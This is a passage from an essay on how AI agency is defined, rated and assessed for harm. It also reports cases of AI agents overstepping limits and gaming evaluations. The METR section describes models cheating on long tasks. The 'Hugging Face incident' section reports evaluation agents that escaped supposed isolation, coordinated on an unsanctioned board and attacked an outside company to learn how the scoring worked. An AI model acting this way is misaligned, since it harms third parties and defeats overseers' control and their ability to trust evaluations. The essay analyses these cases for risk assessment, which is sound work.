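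Evidence about internal states could help show whether the agent acts for reasons. Researchers could look for activations that represent the feature as dropped, alter them, and check whether the decision changes, much as Arghal and colleagues tried to do with a model's map of a maze. They could also check whether the same activations guide the agent when it writes documentation or estimates costs, which would help test Newen and Starzak's first condition. To test for reflection, they would need to find an assessment of the reason that can stop the deletion, then show that the deletion goes ahead when this assessment is blocked. These results would support the claim that the agent acts for reasons, but they would not settle whether such reflection is enough without consciousness.

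The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids the problem by not requiring intelligence for agency. According to van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, he holds that language models such as ChatGPT can be seen as "intelligence-free" agents. If agency doesn't depend on having reasons, it doesn't matter whether a model only imitates them. Floridi judges agency by features such as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, at a chosen level of abstraction. The coding agent does well on these, but Kagan and colleagues point out that a sufficiently complex thermostat would also count as an agent, a conclusion they think most people would reject. Van Lier does not think that language models are free of intelligence, and she doubts that they are agents, a word she would keep for systems that things can be "up to".

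### Agency and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. According to the dominant view, this depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think that a certain kind of agency would also be enough. Dung doesn't commit himself to this view, but he uses his dimensions of agency to ask which kind that would be. A system without even minimal goal-directedness has no interests that agency could ground. Planning adds interests in the future, which might affect whether destroying the system is wrong. But neither goal-directedness nor planning shows that the interests matter *to* the system. Dung suggests that reflection might, because a being that considers and endorses its interests takes an attitude of care towards them.

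Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, treat robust agency, like consciousness, as a possible route to moral status. They distinguish three levels of agency. A system with intentional agency pursues goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions. Reflective agency adds the ability to endorse those states, and rational agency adds the ability to assess them by rational standards. They claim only that there is a realistic chance both that robust agency suffices for moral status and that some AI systems in the near future will have computational features that suffice for robust agency. They think this chance is enough for companies to start preparing.

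Critics can attack either premise. Defenders of the sentience view deny the first, arguing that nothing can go well or badly for a system that feels nothing, however carefully it reviews its goals. Formosa and colleagues' conclusion about current systems counts against the second, at least for systems like today's. Kagan and colleagues warn that mistaking mimicry for agency leads people to attribute moral status to systems that lack it. They also say that two systems with the same informational properties need not have the same moral standing.

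The thermostat has nothing that could count as endorsing a goal. The coding agent can write that it cares about finishing a repair and would rather not stop halfway, but it learned from text in which people wrote many such sentences. Anyone who thinks reflective endorsement confers moral status would need to know whether the agent is reporting an assessment that affects what it does.

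## How agency is used to assess harms

Most people who assess the harms of deployed systems rate each system on a few dimensions that they can judge from documents and behaviour, because they cannot wait for agreement on whether a coding agent acts for reasons. They then use the ratings to decide how much testing or supervision the system needs.

OpenAI researchers took this approach in 2023, when Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, defined "agenticness" as how far a system can achieve complex goals in complex surroundings, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. It has four components:

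- goal complexity: how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve;
- environmental complexity: how complex the surroundings are in which it can achieve them, so that a program that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess;
- adaptability: how well it copes with new or unexpected circumstances;
- independent execution: how reliably it achieves its goals with little human intervention.

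When Chan and colleagues denied that factory robots have agency, their list of characteristics did not include environmental complexity. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, moral standing and self-motivation, and regard it as useful. For example, a model that can browse the web and revise its own searches may give more accurate answers.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, but the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Since each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every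 uncompensated direct harm. They propose seven practices, including automatic monitoring, limits on what a system may do, and ways to interrupt it.

This proposal depends little on its definition of agency. Shavit and colleagues say that many or all of the practices would also apply under other definitions, and they give no scale for the four components.

### Ratings in levels

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The autonomy levels come from a scheme for self-driving cars. At A.1 a system performs one automated task, at A.3 it handles most tasks but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight. Goal complexity ranges from systems that pursue one goal directly (GC.1) to systems that generate their own goals (GC.5),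 and generality ranges from a single task (G.1) to all human cognitive tasks (G.5).

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A mediated environment is one where the system affects the real world only through people.

| Environment | Constrained power to change it | Intermediate power | Comprehensive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
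| Mediated | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system that can only observe gets E.0. In effect, the table adds the two rankings with equal weight, so the problem of combining dimensions also arises within a single dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need to change between uses.

They rate four systems.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo self-driving car |
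|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without supervision, but people start and end its games, and it can affect only the result of a game. The Waymo car has the highest efficacy because it acts directly on traffic and its actions are hard to undo. Strong Pareto, the rule that ranks systems without weighting the dimensions, settles three of the six comparisons, placing Claude above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo above AlphaGo. It doesn't rank Waymo and Claude against each other because Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy while Claude is more general.

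Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't need an overall ranking, because they use each dimension to choose a different safeguard.

| Dimension | Safeguard when the rating is low | Safeguard when the rating is high |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system |
| Efficacy | Basic controls | Comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments |
| Goal complexity | Comparing outputs with human examples | Layered evaluation, and methods for examining the model's internal reasoning |
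| Generality | Rules for one sector | Rules that cover several sectors |

Rating each dimension separately avoids the main difficulty with Chan and colleagues' threshold for deployment, since a regulator can require monitoring based on one rating and an impact assessment based on another. The dimensions still interact. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and robustly aligned with what people want.

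How to assign the levels is less clear. For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.33 means constrained impact and 0.67 or more means comprehensive impact. Empowerment is measured in bits, so an assessor might convert it to this scale by dividing it by its largest possible value. After one minute, the thermostat with a sensor accurate to 0.1 °C has 1 bit out of a possible 1, so its impact is comprehensive. After 30 minutes it has about 5 bits out of a possible 30, or 0.17, so its impact is constrained. The cut-offs therefore mean little unless the assessor specifies the time span and the sensor.

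Some systems also fit none of the three environments. A coding agent that changes a live payment system, for example, is not in a simulation, does not need a person to carry out its actions, and does not act on physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat Claude's use of tools as mainly mediated, with some capacity to affect the world more directly. This places it at E.3, the same level a thermostat would get for its constrained power in a physical room.

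Even so, their scheme compares the two test systems better than the 2023 list does. The thermostat would get A.1, E.3, GC.1 and G.1. If the unattended coding agent gets the same ratings as Claude with tools, it ranks above the thermostat, because it ties on efficacy and leads on everything else. Turning on approvals would lower the agent's autonomy rating, but probably not below A.1. This ranking depends on reading A.1 as "one automated task". A rater who reasoned that the thermostat performs all its tasks without oversight, because it has only one, would have to give it A.5.

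### Autonomy and the user's role

Many assessors worry most about autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. This is plausible for a given system, because handing over control removes someone who might have stopped a mistake. Autonomy is a less reliable guide to risk when comparing different systems. A thermostat runs unsupervised and can do little damage, while a coding agent with access to a hospital's records could do a lot of damage even with a tired user approving its commands.

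The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers and agents know how an agent behaves. The levels are easy to understand, but they describe an arrangement between a system and its user. For example, a thermostat is at the top level because the householder is an observer, while a coding agent whose user approves each command seems to belong one level lower.

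### The AI Agent Index

Casper and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to decide which systems qualified for their index, but did not score the systems that qualified. They made discretionary exceptions for a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3. Of the 67 systems, 45 came from developers in the United States and 50 specialised in software engineering or computer use.

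Developers published much more about what their systems could do than about how safe they were. They released documentation for 47 systems and code for 33. Casper and colleagues found a formal safety policy for only 13 (19.4%), internal safety evaluations for 5 (7.5%) and external ones for 6 (9%). These figures count only public information, so some companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

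The latest edition found, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covers 30 systems as of the end of 2025. They replaced the four characteristics with criteria that an outsider can check more easily, drawing on Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Feng and colleagues:

- autonomy: the user and the agent at least share the planning and the work, which is the second of Feng and colleagues' levels;
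- goal complexity: given a high-level task, the agent can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own;
- environmental interaction: the agent can choose its tools and has permission to change things on a computer;
- generality: the agent can handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A system also had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills, and important by some measure, such as being made by a company worth at least $1 billion. Claude Code qualified because it can do general tasks by writing code, whereas GitHub Copilot was too specialised. A thermostat fails at least three of the agency criteria, since it has no tools to choose between, doesn't break tasks into steps and can't take on a new task.

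Easier checks are less closely connected to the property being assessed. Staufer and colleagues describe goal complexity as the ability to pursue objectives such as "make money" through long-term planning. Three tool calls are weak evidence of this ability, since a system could make them by running the same failing test three times.

| Public information | 2024 index | 2025 index |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | 67 | 30 |
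| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19.4%) | 15 (50%) |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
| Outside safety testing | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

The table is not good evidence of a trend, because academic groups built 18 of the systems in the first index, while the second favours large companies, which are more likely to have a written safety framework. The categories also differ slightly between editions. Only four of the 30 systems had safety documents about the agent itself (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). Documents about the underlying model give little information about what happens once a company adds tools and permissions.

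Staufer and colleagues also recorded levels of autonomy. Chat assistants that wait for the user after each set of actions were mostly at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents, which click and type on websites, at levels 4 to 5. One product can operate at several levels. ChatGPT Agent can answer a question or act on a website from the same text box, so users may not realise that a request will have real consequences. HubSpot's business agents work closely with the user during set-up but can run at level 5 afterwards, when a change in a database triggers them.

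Developers disclosed less about safety for the more autonomous categories of agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 60% of the safety entries on browser agents and 66% of those on business agents, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Perplexity's browser agent Comet had the highest autonomy in the index, but they found no safety evaluation of it as an agent and no outside testing.

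### What laws and standards call an agent

Regulators mostly work without a definition of an agent. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, March 2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and reported that no binding legal definition of agentic AI was in wide use.

| Body or document | Treatment of agents |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No separate definition; agents fall under "AI system", which covers "varying levels of autonomy" |
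| OECD and G7 | No separate category; the G7 singles out "the most advanced foundation models" |
| NIST, the US standards institute | No separate definition in its risk framework, which also refers to levels of autonomy |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | No formal legal definition; its guidance describes language models combined with tools |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | A non-binding description that reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents |

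Osmond and Jego think these documents locate agency in the wrong place. They argue that the most advanced language model has no agency if it only generates text, while an older model becomes highly agentic once a company puts it in a loop and lets it change a database. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the compatible point that adding tools or memory can change the profile of a system built on the same model.

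Osmond and Jego also reject levels of autonomy. In their view, a system becomes agentic when its structure changes from producing one answer to acting, observing the result and acting again. The coding agent has this structure whether or not the user approves its commands, so their test classifies it more consistently than a test based on directness of impact. But a hospital would still want to know whether user approval was required. Osmond and Jego also warn that a rule covering only Level 4 and 5 systems would exempt dangerous Level 3 agents. That warning is hard to explain without accepting that the levels mean something.

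Definitions matter most when several companies build one system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) trace most legal and technical definitions of these terms to the OECD. They propose defining a modern AI model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Under these definitions, the coding agent's tools, permissions and approval settings belong to the system.

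The EU AI Act gives different duties to companies that provide models and companies that provide or use systems. Osmond and Jego say the Act offers no clear way to assign liability for what happens when a company takes another company's open model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. Sun and colleagues report that a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the material. A court that reasoned similarly about a coding agent might hold responsible the company that gave the agent access to the database.

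### Time horizons and cheating

Assessors often rate planning or goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. This is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest this kind of measure for goal complexity, and it could also be a proxy for long-term planning as Chan and colleagues describe it.

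METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 70 hours, and it completes four honestly, cheats on two and fails four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the attempts with cheating are excluded and 60% if cheating counts as success.

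| Treatment of the two cheated attempts | Success rate on 70-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 out of 10 | Below 70 hours |
| Leave them out | 4 out of 8 | 70 hours |
| Count them as successes | 6 out of 10 | Above 70 hours |

If success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, reclassifying a few attempts can greatly change the task length at which the success rate is 50%. METR did not regard the June figures as robust. It had said in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

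Better tasks would narrow the range, but part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A cheated attempt is a failure if the goal is to do the task and a success if the goal is to get the score. The same problem arises in the date function example, where the coding agent can repair the function or just make the tests pass. Neither way of counting measures planning well. Crediting a model with a 70-hour task greatly overstates how far ahead it planned if it found a shortcut in ten minutes, while scoring the attempt as a failure misses real planning if the shortcut took many connected steps.

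Even when a system completes a long task without cheating, its success may not show that it can plan over the long term. A task may take a person 70 hours because it consists of a thousand small, independent corrections. Chan and colleagues defined long-term planning by decisions that depend on one another, so a time horizon would measure it better if all of METR's long tasks required such decisions.

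Presgraves points out that time horizons also don't measure whether a system does anything without being given a task. As an independent researcher, he proposed the Autonomous Agency Scale in July 2026, which includes an "Idle-Gap Test" for this. The tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then watches for activity that comes from the system's internal state. In his ratings, none of the three task agents (Claude Code, Manus and Hermes) did anything under these conditions. The only system that passed was Airi, a companion program he developed himself.

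This test is of limited use for assessing harm, because a system that does nothing between tasks can still do damage during one. The thermostat would presumably score 2 out of 5 for acting on its environment while idle, because it follows a fixed rule, and Claude Code scores 0, yet few people would conclude that the thermostat needs closer supervision.

### The Hugging Face incident

In an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. METR investigated and reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that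 about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked, not at stealing the answers.

Chan and colleagues' four characteristics give roughly these ratings for the agents.

| Characteristic | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High | The agents found methods that nobody had set out for them, including the message board |
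| Directness of impact | High | They affected another company's systems, and OpenAI identified them only a week later, so it is unlikely that anyone was approving their actions |
| Goal-directedness | High, though the goal is uncertain | Much of their behaviour fits the aim of understanding the scoring |
| Long-term planning | Uncertain | The attack lasted three days, but this does not show that any single agent planned so far ahead |

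The ratings partly explain what happened. The agents rated high on directness, so they could harm an outside company without anyone acting on their advice. They also strongly pursued an unintended objective, which Chan and colleagues feared when they connected goal-directedness with reward hacking.

But a single agent in the same evaluation could have received the same ratings. The ratings omit that each agent could exchange messages with a thousand others, share what it found, or join an attack already under way. They also don't explain why about 500 agents stayed out of the attack, if all the agents had similar models and instructions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues for studying agentic AI as a whole system, and lists cooperation and competition with other agents among the difficulties. An assessor following that advice would also rate the group: how many agents it contains,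 which channels connect them, and whether one agent's discovery can change what the rest do.

The incident also gives some support to the European Data Protection Supervisor's separate category for systems of several agents. Osmond and Jego are right that a single agent can be agentic, but a group may need safeguards that a single agent does not. A definition that requires a coordinator could still exclude the July case, because the agents communicated through a board that nobody had authorised.

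Faulty isolation is a different omission because it concerns the agents' surroundings. An assessor who believed before July that the agents were isolated would reasonably have rated their directness of impact as low. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, agents confined to a simulation can't score above E.3, however capable they are. Both ratings would have been wrong, and no test of planning or goal-directedness could have revealed why. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the worry that capable agents may escape such confinement. As a precaution, an assessor could rate a system twice, once assuming its isolation works and once assuming it fails, and choose safeguards by the second rating when the difference is large.

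### Whether ratings predict harm

Agency ratings are useful for assessing harm only if systems with higher ratings cause more harm or worse kinds of harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their levels as preliminary and say that choosing and validating measures for each dimension will still take significant work. Staufer and colleagues recorded public information about agents but did not test their behavior.

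In their index, browser agents, the category with the highest autonomy, were more likely than other agents to have known security incidents or reported concerns. Two of the five browser agents were affected (40%), compared with six of the other 25 agents (24%). This is only a hint of a link between autonomy and security problems, because with one fewer affected browser agent, their rate would have been 20%, lower than that of the other agents. Researchers may also look harder for faults in well-known products, and companies that disclose more may appear to have more incidents.

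To test whether agency ratings predict harm, researchers would need to have raters score many systems by the same rules before any incidents occurred, then count harms relative to how much each system was used. They would also need to check whether the ratings predicted harm better than simpler facts, such as the model's capability or permissions. Raters would need to score autonomy and efficacy separately, because autonomy might predict how often things go wrong and efficacy how badly. The index could not supply all the cases, because it covers only publicly available products. It would have left out agents running inside a company's own evaluation, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

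## The objection that agency depends on the observer's choices

Before rating a system, an assessor has to decide what counts as part of it, which features to record, which goals to consider and which changes matter. These choices make up a reference frame. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that nobody can call a system an agent without first making such choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* later reached much the same conclusion from reinforcement learning. If they are right, two assessors can disagree about whether a system is an agent without either being mistaken.

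### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders express the choice in terms of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi uses wine to illustrate how different purposes call for different observables. A taster needs to know about acidity and colour, a buyer about maker and price, and a cellar manager about serving temperature and the quantity left.

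A level of abstraction can also make a system look more random than it is. Floridi imagines someone who can see a chessboard only along its columns. A rook that moves up its column seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen by chance. If the observer adds a view along the rows, the two views together reveal the whole game.

For Floridi and Sanders, a system is an agent at a given level if it shows three properties there:

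- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

One example is Menace, a machine Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to learn noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. If it draws, the operator returns each bead with one more of the same colour, and if it wins, with three more. For example, if a box holds four beads for each of two moves, the first move has a 50% chance of being chosen. One win with that move raises its chance to 7 in 11, or 64%. After enough games, Menace stops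 losing.

| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A series of games, the beads and the operating rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the second row, Menace seems to change how it plays. In the third row, the observer can see that one fixed rule for moving beads explains all the changes.

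A household thermostat isn't an agent at any obvious level. An observer who records the temperature and the switch sees a device that only reacts. If the observer records only the switch, it seems to move without a stimulus, so the thermostat looks autonomous but no longer interactive. The thermostat never changes its rule at either level. Floridi and Sanders discuss a hospital thermostat that also monitors patients' well-being. That thermostat would become an agent only if it could change its own state unprompted and revise its own criteria.

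The coding agent is more like Menace. It looks adaptable to someone who records only its commands and their results, but not to someone who also has the transcript and the fixed weights.

Floridi and Sanders think a level of abstraction that hides the code is appropriate for most modern software, because users can't inspect the code. But on this view, if a company published its model's weights and scaffolding, the coding agent could stop being an agent even though it behaved exactly as before.

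### Moral agency without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. They judge the agent with a threshold function, which turns the observables into a single value, and a tolerance that people set. The agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the tolerance, and evil if any action does not.

For the hospital thermostat, the value is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, the value can simply be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. A filter that misplaces 0.3% of messages is good if the tolerance is 1% and evil if the tolerance is 0.1%. The moral verdict therefore depends on people's choice of both observables and tolerance.

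Floridi and Sanders conclude that artificial systems can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility. A search-and-rescue dog does good by finding a missing person, although it may regard the search as a game and nobody holds it morally responsible. In the same way, Floridi and Sanders would identify a program as the source of a harm without blaming it. People could then modify, disconnect or delete the program.

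In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) replies that moral agency requires sentience. She imagines beings that act just as we do but feel nothing, and argues that they couldn't be moral agents because understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain. She also objects that Floridi and Sanders' notion of autonomy fits tornadoes, which move without human help.

The tornado is a problem for the autonomy condition alone, but Floridi and Sanders also require adaptability, and a tornado doesn't revise the rules by which it moves. Véliz's main objection is harder to answer. Floridi and Sanders can count mindless systems as moral agents because they require less of moral agents than most philosophers do, and it isn't obvious what calling an email filter "evil" adds to calling it unreliable. But her claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons seems weaker than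 it did in 2021. A user can now change what a coding agent does by explaining why a test matters, though this doesn't show that the explanation is a reason for the agent.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It holds that the designer of a system that changes its own programming stays responsible, however autonomous the system becomes. This is easier to accept because the designer and the user work at different levels, as with Menace, whose designer knows about the beads even if its opponent doesn't.

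*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises all three criteria and observes that moral agents, on this account, are essentially systems viewed at one particular level. Floridi and Sanders can answer that the choice of level isn't arbitrary, since people can compare levels by how informative they are or how well they explain the data. They also hold that most things, such as a magnetic strip that holds kitchen knives, are not agents at any level. But ranking levels by how informative they are could undermine their own examples, because the most informative level for Menace includes the beads, and at that level it isn't an agent.

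### Four conditions and four choices

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel, André Barreto and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divide the biological definition of agency into four conditions. They argue that an observer must make a separate choice to apply each one.

An observer must first choose a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the world, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program that uses a neural network could enclose the whole network and its random-number generator, or just the last few layers. The choice changes what the program observes, and with it quantities such as its best policy.

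The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. An observer can make this distinction precise with a causal model, but the result depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

The third condition is that the system has a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, whatever its input. An observer can still say that its goal is 20 °C. More generally, every behaviour is optimal under the zero reward function, which gives every outcome a reward of 0, because no other behaviour could earn more. The observer therefore needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

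The fourth condition is adaptation, where the observer has to choose which changes count. A policy that maps each situation to an action is adaptive if any change of output counts, because its output changes with the situation, but not if only a change in the mapping counts. The working thermostat is therefore adaptive only under the first criterion. The observer faced the same choice with Menace, in deciding whether moving beads changed its rule or only its state.

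Abel, Barreto and colleagues make a philosophical argument. They say that they have neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof, and call both natural next steps. Their claim about boundaries is also stronger than their claim about the source of action. They say that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, but only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give opposite results about the source of action.

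The argument better supports the claim that every judgement about agency needs a frame than the claim that reasonable frames usually give different answers. A rock's behaviour is optimal under a reward function that is always zero, but few people would consider the rock an agent for that reason. It could be that a rock doesn't count as an agent in any frame that anyone has a reason to use, and that a healthy adult counts as one in nearly all of them.

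### The comparison with velocity

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But velocity also depends on a frame, and people measure it without trouble. If a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are objective, and someone who measured 5 relative to the train would be wrong.

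Many measurements of agency could work the same way. Once two observers agree on the boundary and the variables, they can use the same log to count how many commands the coding agent ran without approval. Kagan and colleagues' own proposal also needs a boundary, and they acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy when one information-processing system operates inside another.

Velocity has a rule for converting results between frames, which agency seems to lack. Adding the train's velocity to the passenger's velocity relative to the train gives the passenger's velocity relative to the ground. No similar calculation shows whether a system that is an agent relative to one boundary is also an agent relative to another.

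Observations made at a detailed level of abstraction can be converted to a less detailed one. Someone who has recorded Menace's games, beads and rules can ignore the beads and work out what an opponent would see. The opponent can't work out the beads from the games, because different mechanisms could produce the same games. It would therefore help if assessors published detailed records along with their verdicts, so that others could apply a less detailed frame to the same data.

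### Rules for choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could provide one if someone formalised it in terms of predictive or explanatory power.

Orseau and colleagues' method already does something similar for goals, and it handles the broken thermostat well. Suppose the device has two possible outputs and gives the same one 100 times. A mechanical description that learns to expect the repeated output assigns this record a probability of 1/101. Assuming that the device has the goal of producing that output gives 1/101 too, so the goal doesn't improve the prediction, and the observer must also pick it out from the other candidate goals. With four equally weighted goals, the probability that the device is an agent is about 0.2, and with a thousand it is about 0.001. The zero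 reward function predicts the record much worse, because it makes both outputs equally likely every time, which gives the record a probability of 1 in 2^100.

Predictive usefulness is less helpful for choosing the boundary or the variables. An observer who records only whether the coding agent's tests pass has one yes-or-no result to predict, while one who records which of 200 files the agent opens at each of ten steps has a much harder task. Because they are predicting different data, a better score for one observer doesn't show that their choice of boundary or variables is right. Orseau and colleagues suggest an outside check, which is to compare their method's results with human judgements.

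A second rule would be to trust verdicts that many frames agree on. This would deal with the rock, but it requires a way to count frames. Menace is an agent at one of the three levels in the table. Someone could add two levels that record a series of games but hide the beads, such as a video and a written list of moves. Menace would then be an agent at three of the five levels, so the majority verdict would change even though Menace had not.

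Requiring agreement across all frames avoids the counting problem but probably excludes too much. If we described a person at the level of individual neurons and the laws governing them, the person's learning might also look like a fixed rule updating a state. If so, people would fail to count as agents for the same reason as Menace. Agreement is still worth reporting because it indicates how much a verdict depends on the frame.

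The most practical rule is to choose the frame that suits a stated purpose, as Floridi does with wine. A car is stationary relative to its driver, but police measure its speed relative to the road because that speed matters more for the damage in a crash. If the purpose is to prevent harm, the frame should include where harm could occur and where someone could stop it. A hospital assessing a coding agent would therefore record the agent's access to patients' files and any approval steps, but could ignore how the agent words its messages.

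Choosing a frame by purpose gives people some room to cheat. A company may prefer a boundary that makes its product look independent if it wants to avoid blame, or like a passive tool if it wants to avoid regulation. Assessors could limit this by stating the purpose and the frame before they see the result. They could also check whether systems that count as agents in the chosen frame cause more of the harm in question. If not, the frame is a poor one for that purpose, however natural it seems.

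### Three boundaries for the coding agent

The effect of the boundary is easiest to see if the other choices stay the same. Suppose a system counts as the source of its actions if something inside the boundary selects them, and that goals may concern text, files or products. Suppose also that a system counts as adapting if a failed attempt changes how it responds to the same new input. The coding agent is repairing the date function, and its first edit hasn't worked.

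| | Model alone | Model with tools | Model with tools, user and developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | The whole transcript | The user's request and the results of commands | Customers' complaints and payments |
| Source of action | Yes: it selects the next output | Yes: it selects the next command | Yes: people and software select what to release |
| A goal that fits | Suitable text | A working function, or passing tests | A product that customers keep using |
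| Adapts after failure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |

The model alone fails because the transcript is its input. Given the same transcript twice, it assigns the same probabilities to its next output. If the boundary also includes the tools and scaffolding, the transcript becomes the system's memory. The same error message can then lead to a different command the second time, because the system has a record of the first attempt. The weights and outputs are the same under both boundaries.

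A stricter test of adaptation would again change which systems pass. If only changes to the weights counted, the model with its tools would fail, but the widest system, which includes the developer, would still pass because the developer can retrain the model. Two assessors who disagree about the coding agent may therefore agree on every fact about it and differ only on whether its memory is part of the system or which changes count as adaptation.

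The choice of boundary also affects directness of impact. If the user is outside the system, requiring their approval at each step makes the system's impact less direct. If the user is inside, approval is an internal step and the system still acts directly.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* describes an agentic system in terms of the interaction between humans, agents and the external environment. There are good reasons to study the widest system, but including people makes the test for agency too easy to pass. A thermostat alone never responds differently after a failure, but a thermostat and its householder together do, because she can turn up the dial or call an engineer if the room stays cold. A programmer with an ordinary text editor would pass too. To find out what the coding agent contributes, an assessor would have to compare the same team with and without it.

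A hospital might reasonably use two of these boundaries. When deciding whether to give the software access to patients' records, it could assess the model together with its tools, because it would be connecting both to the database. To decide who must pay if the records disappear, it would need the widest boundary, which includes whoever granted the access and whoever chose to sell the product. A supplier's assessment of the model alone, even if accurate, wouldn't be enough for either decision.

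## The objection that agency is attributed by people and not possessed by systems

Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status that people grant to one another, and sometimes to other things, when they hold each other to account for what happens. On this view, agency is not a fact about a system, even relative to a chosen boundary and set of variables. If they are right, no test of a model can find its agency, and it makes no sense to say that models have more agency each year.

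### A status that people grant

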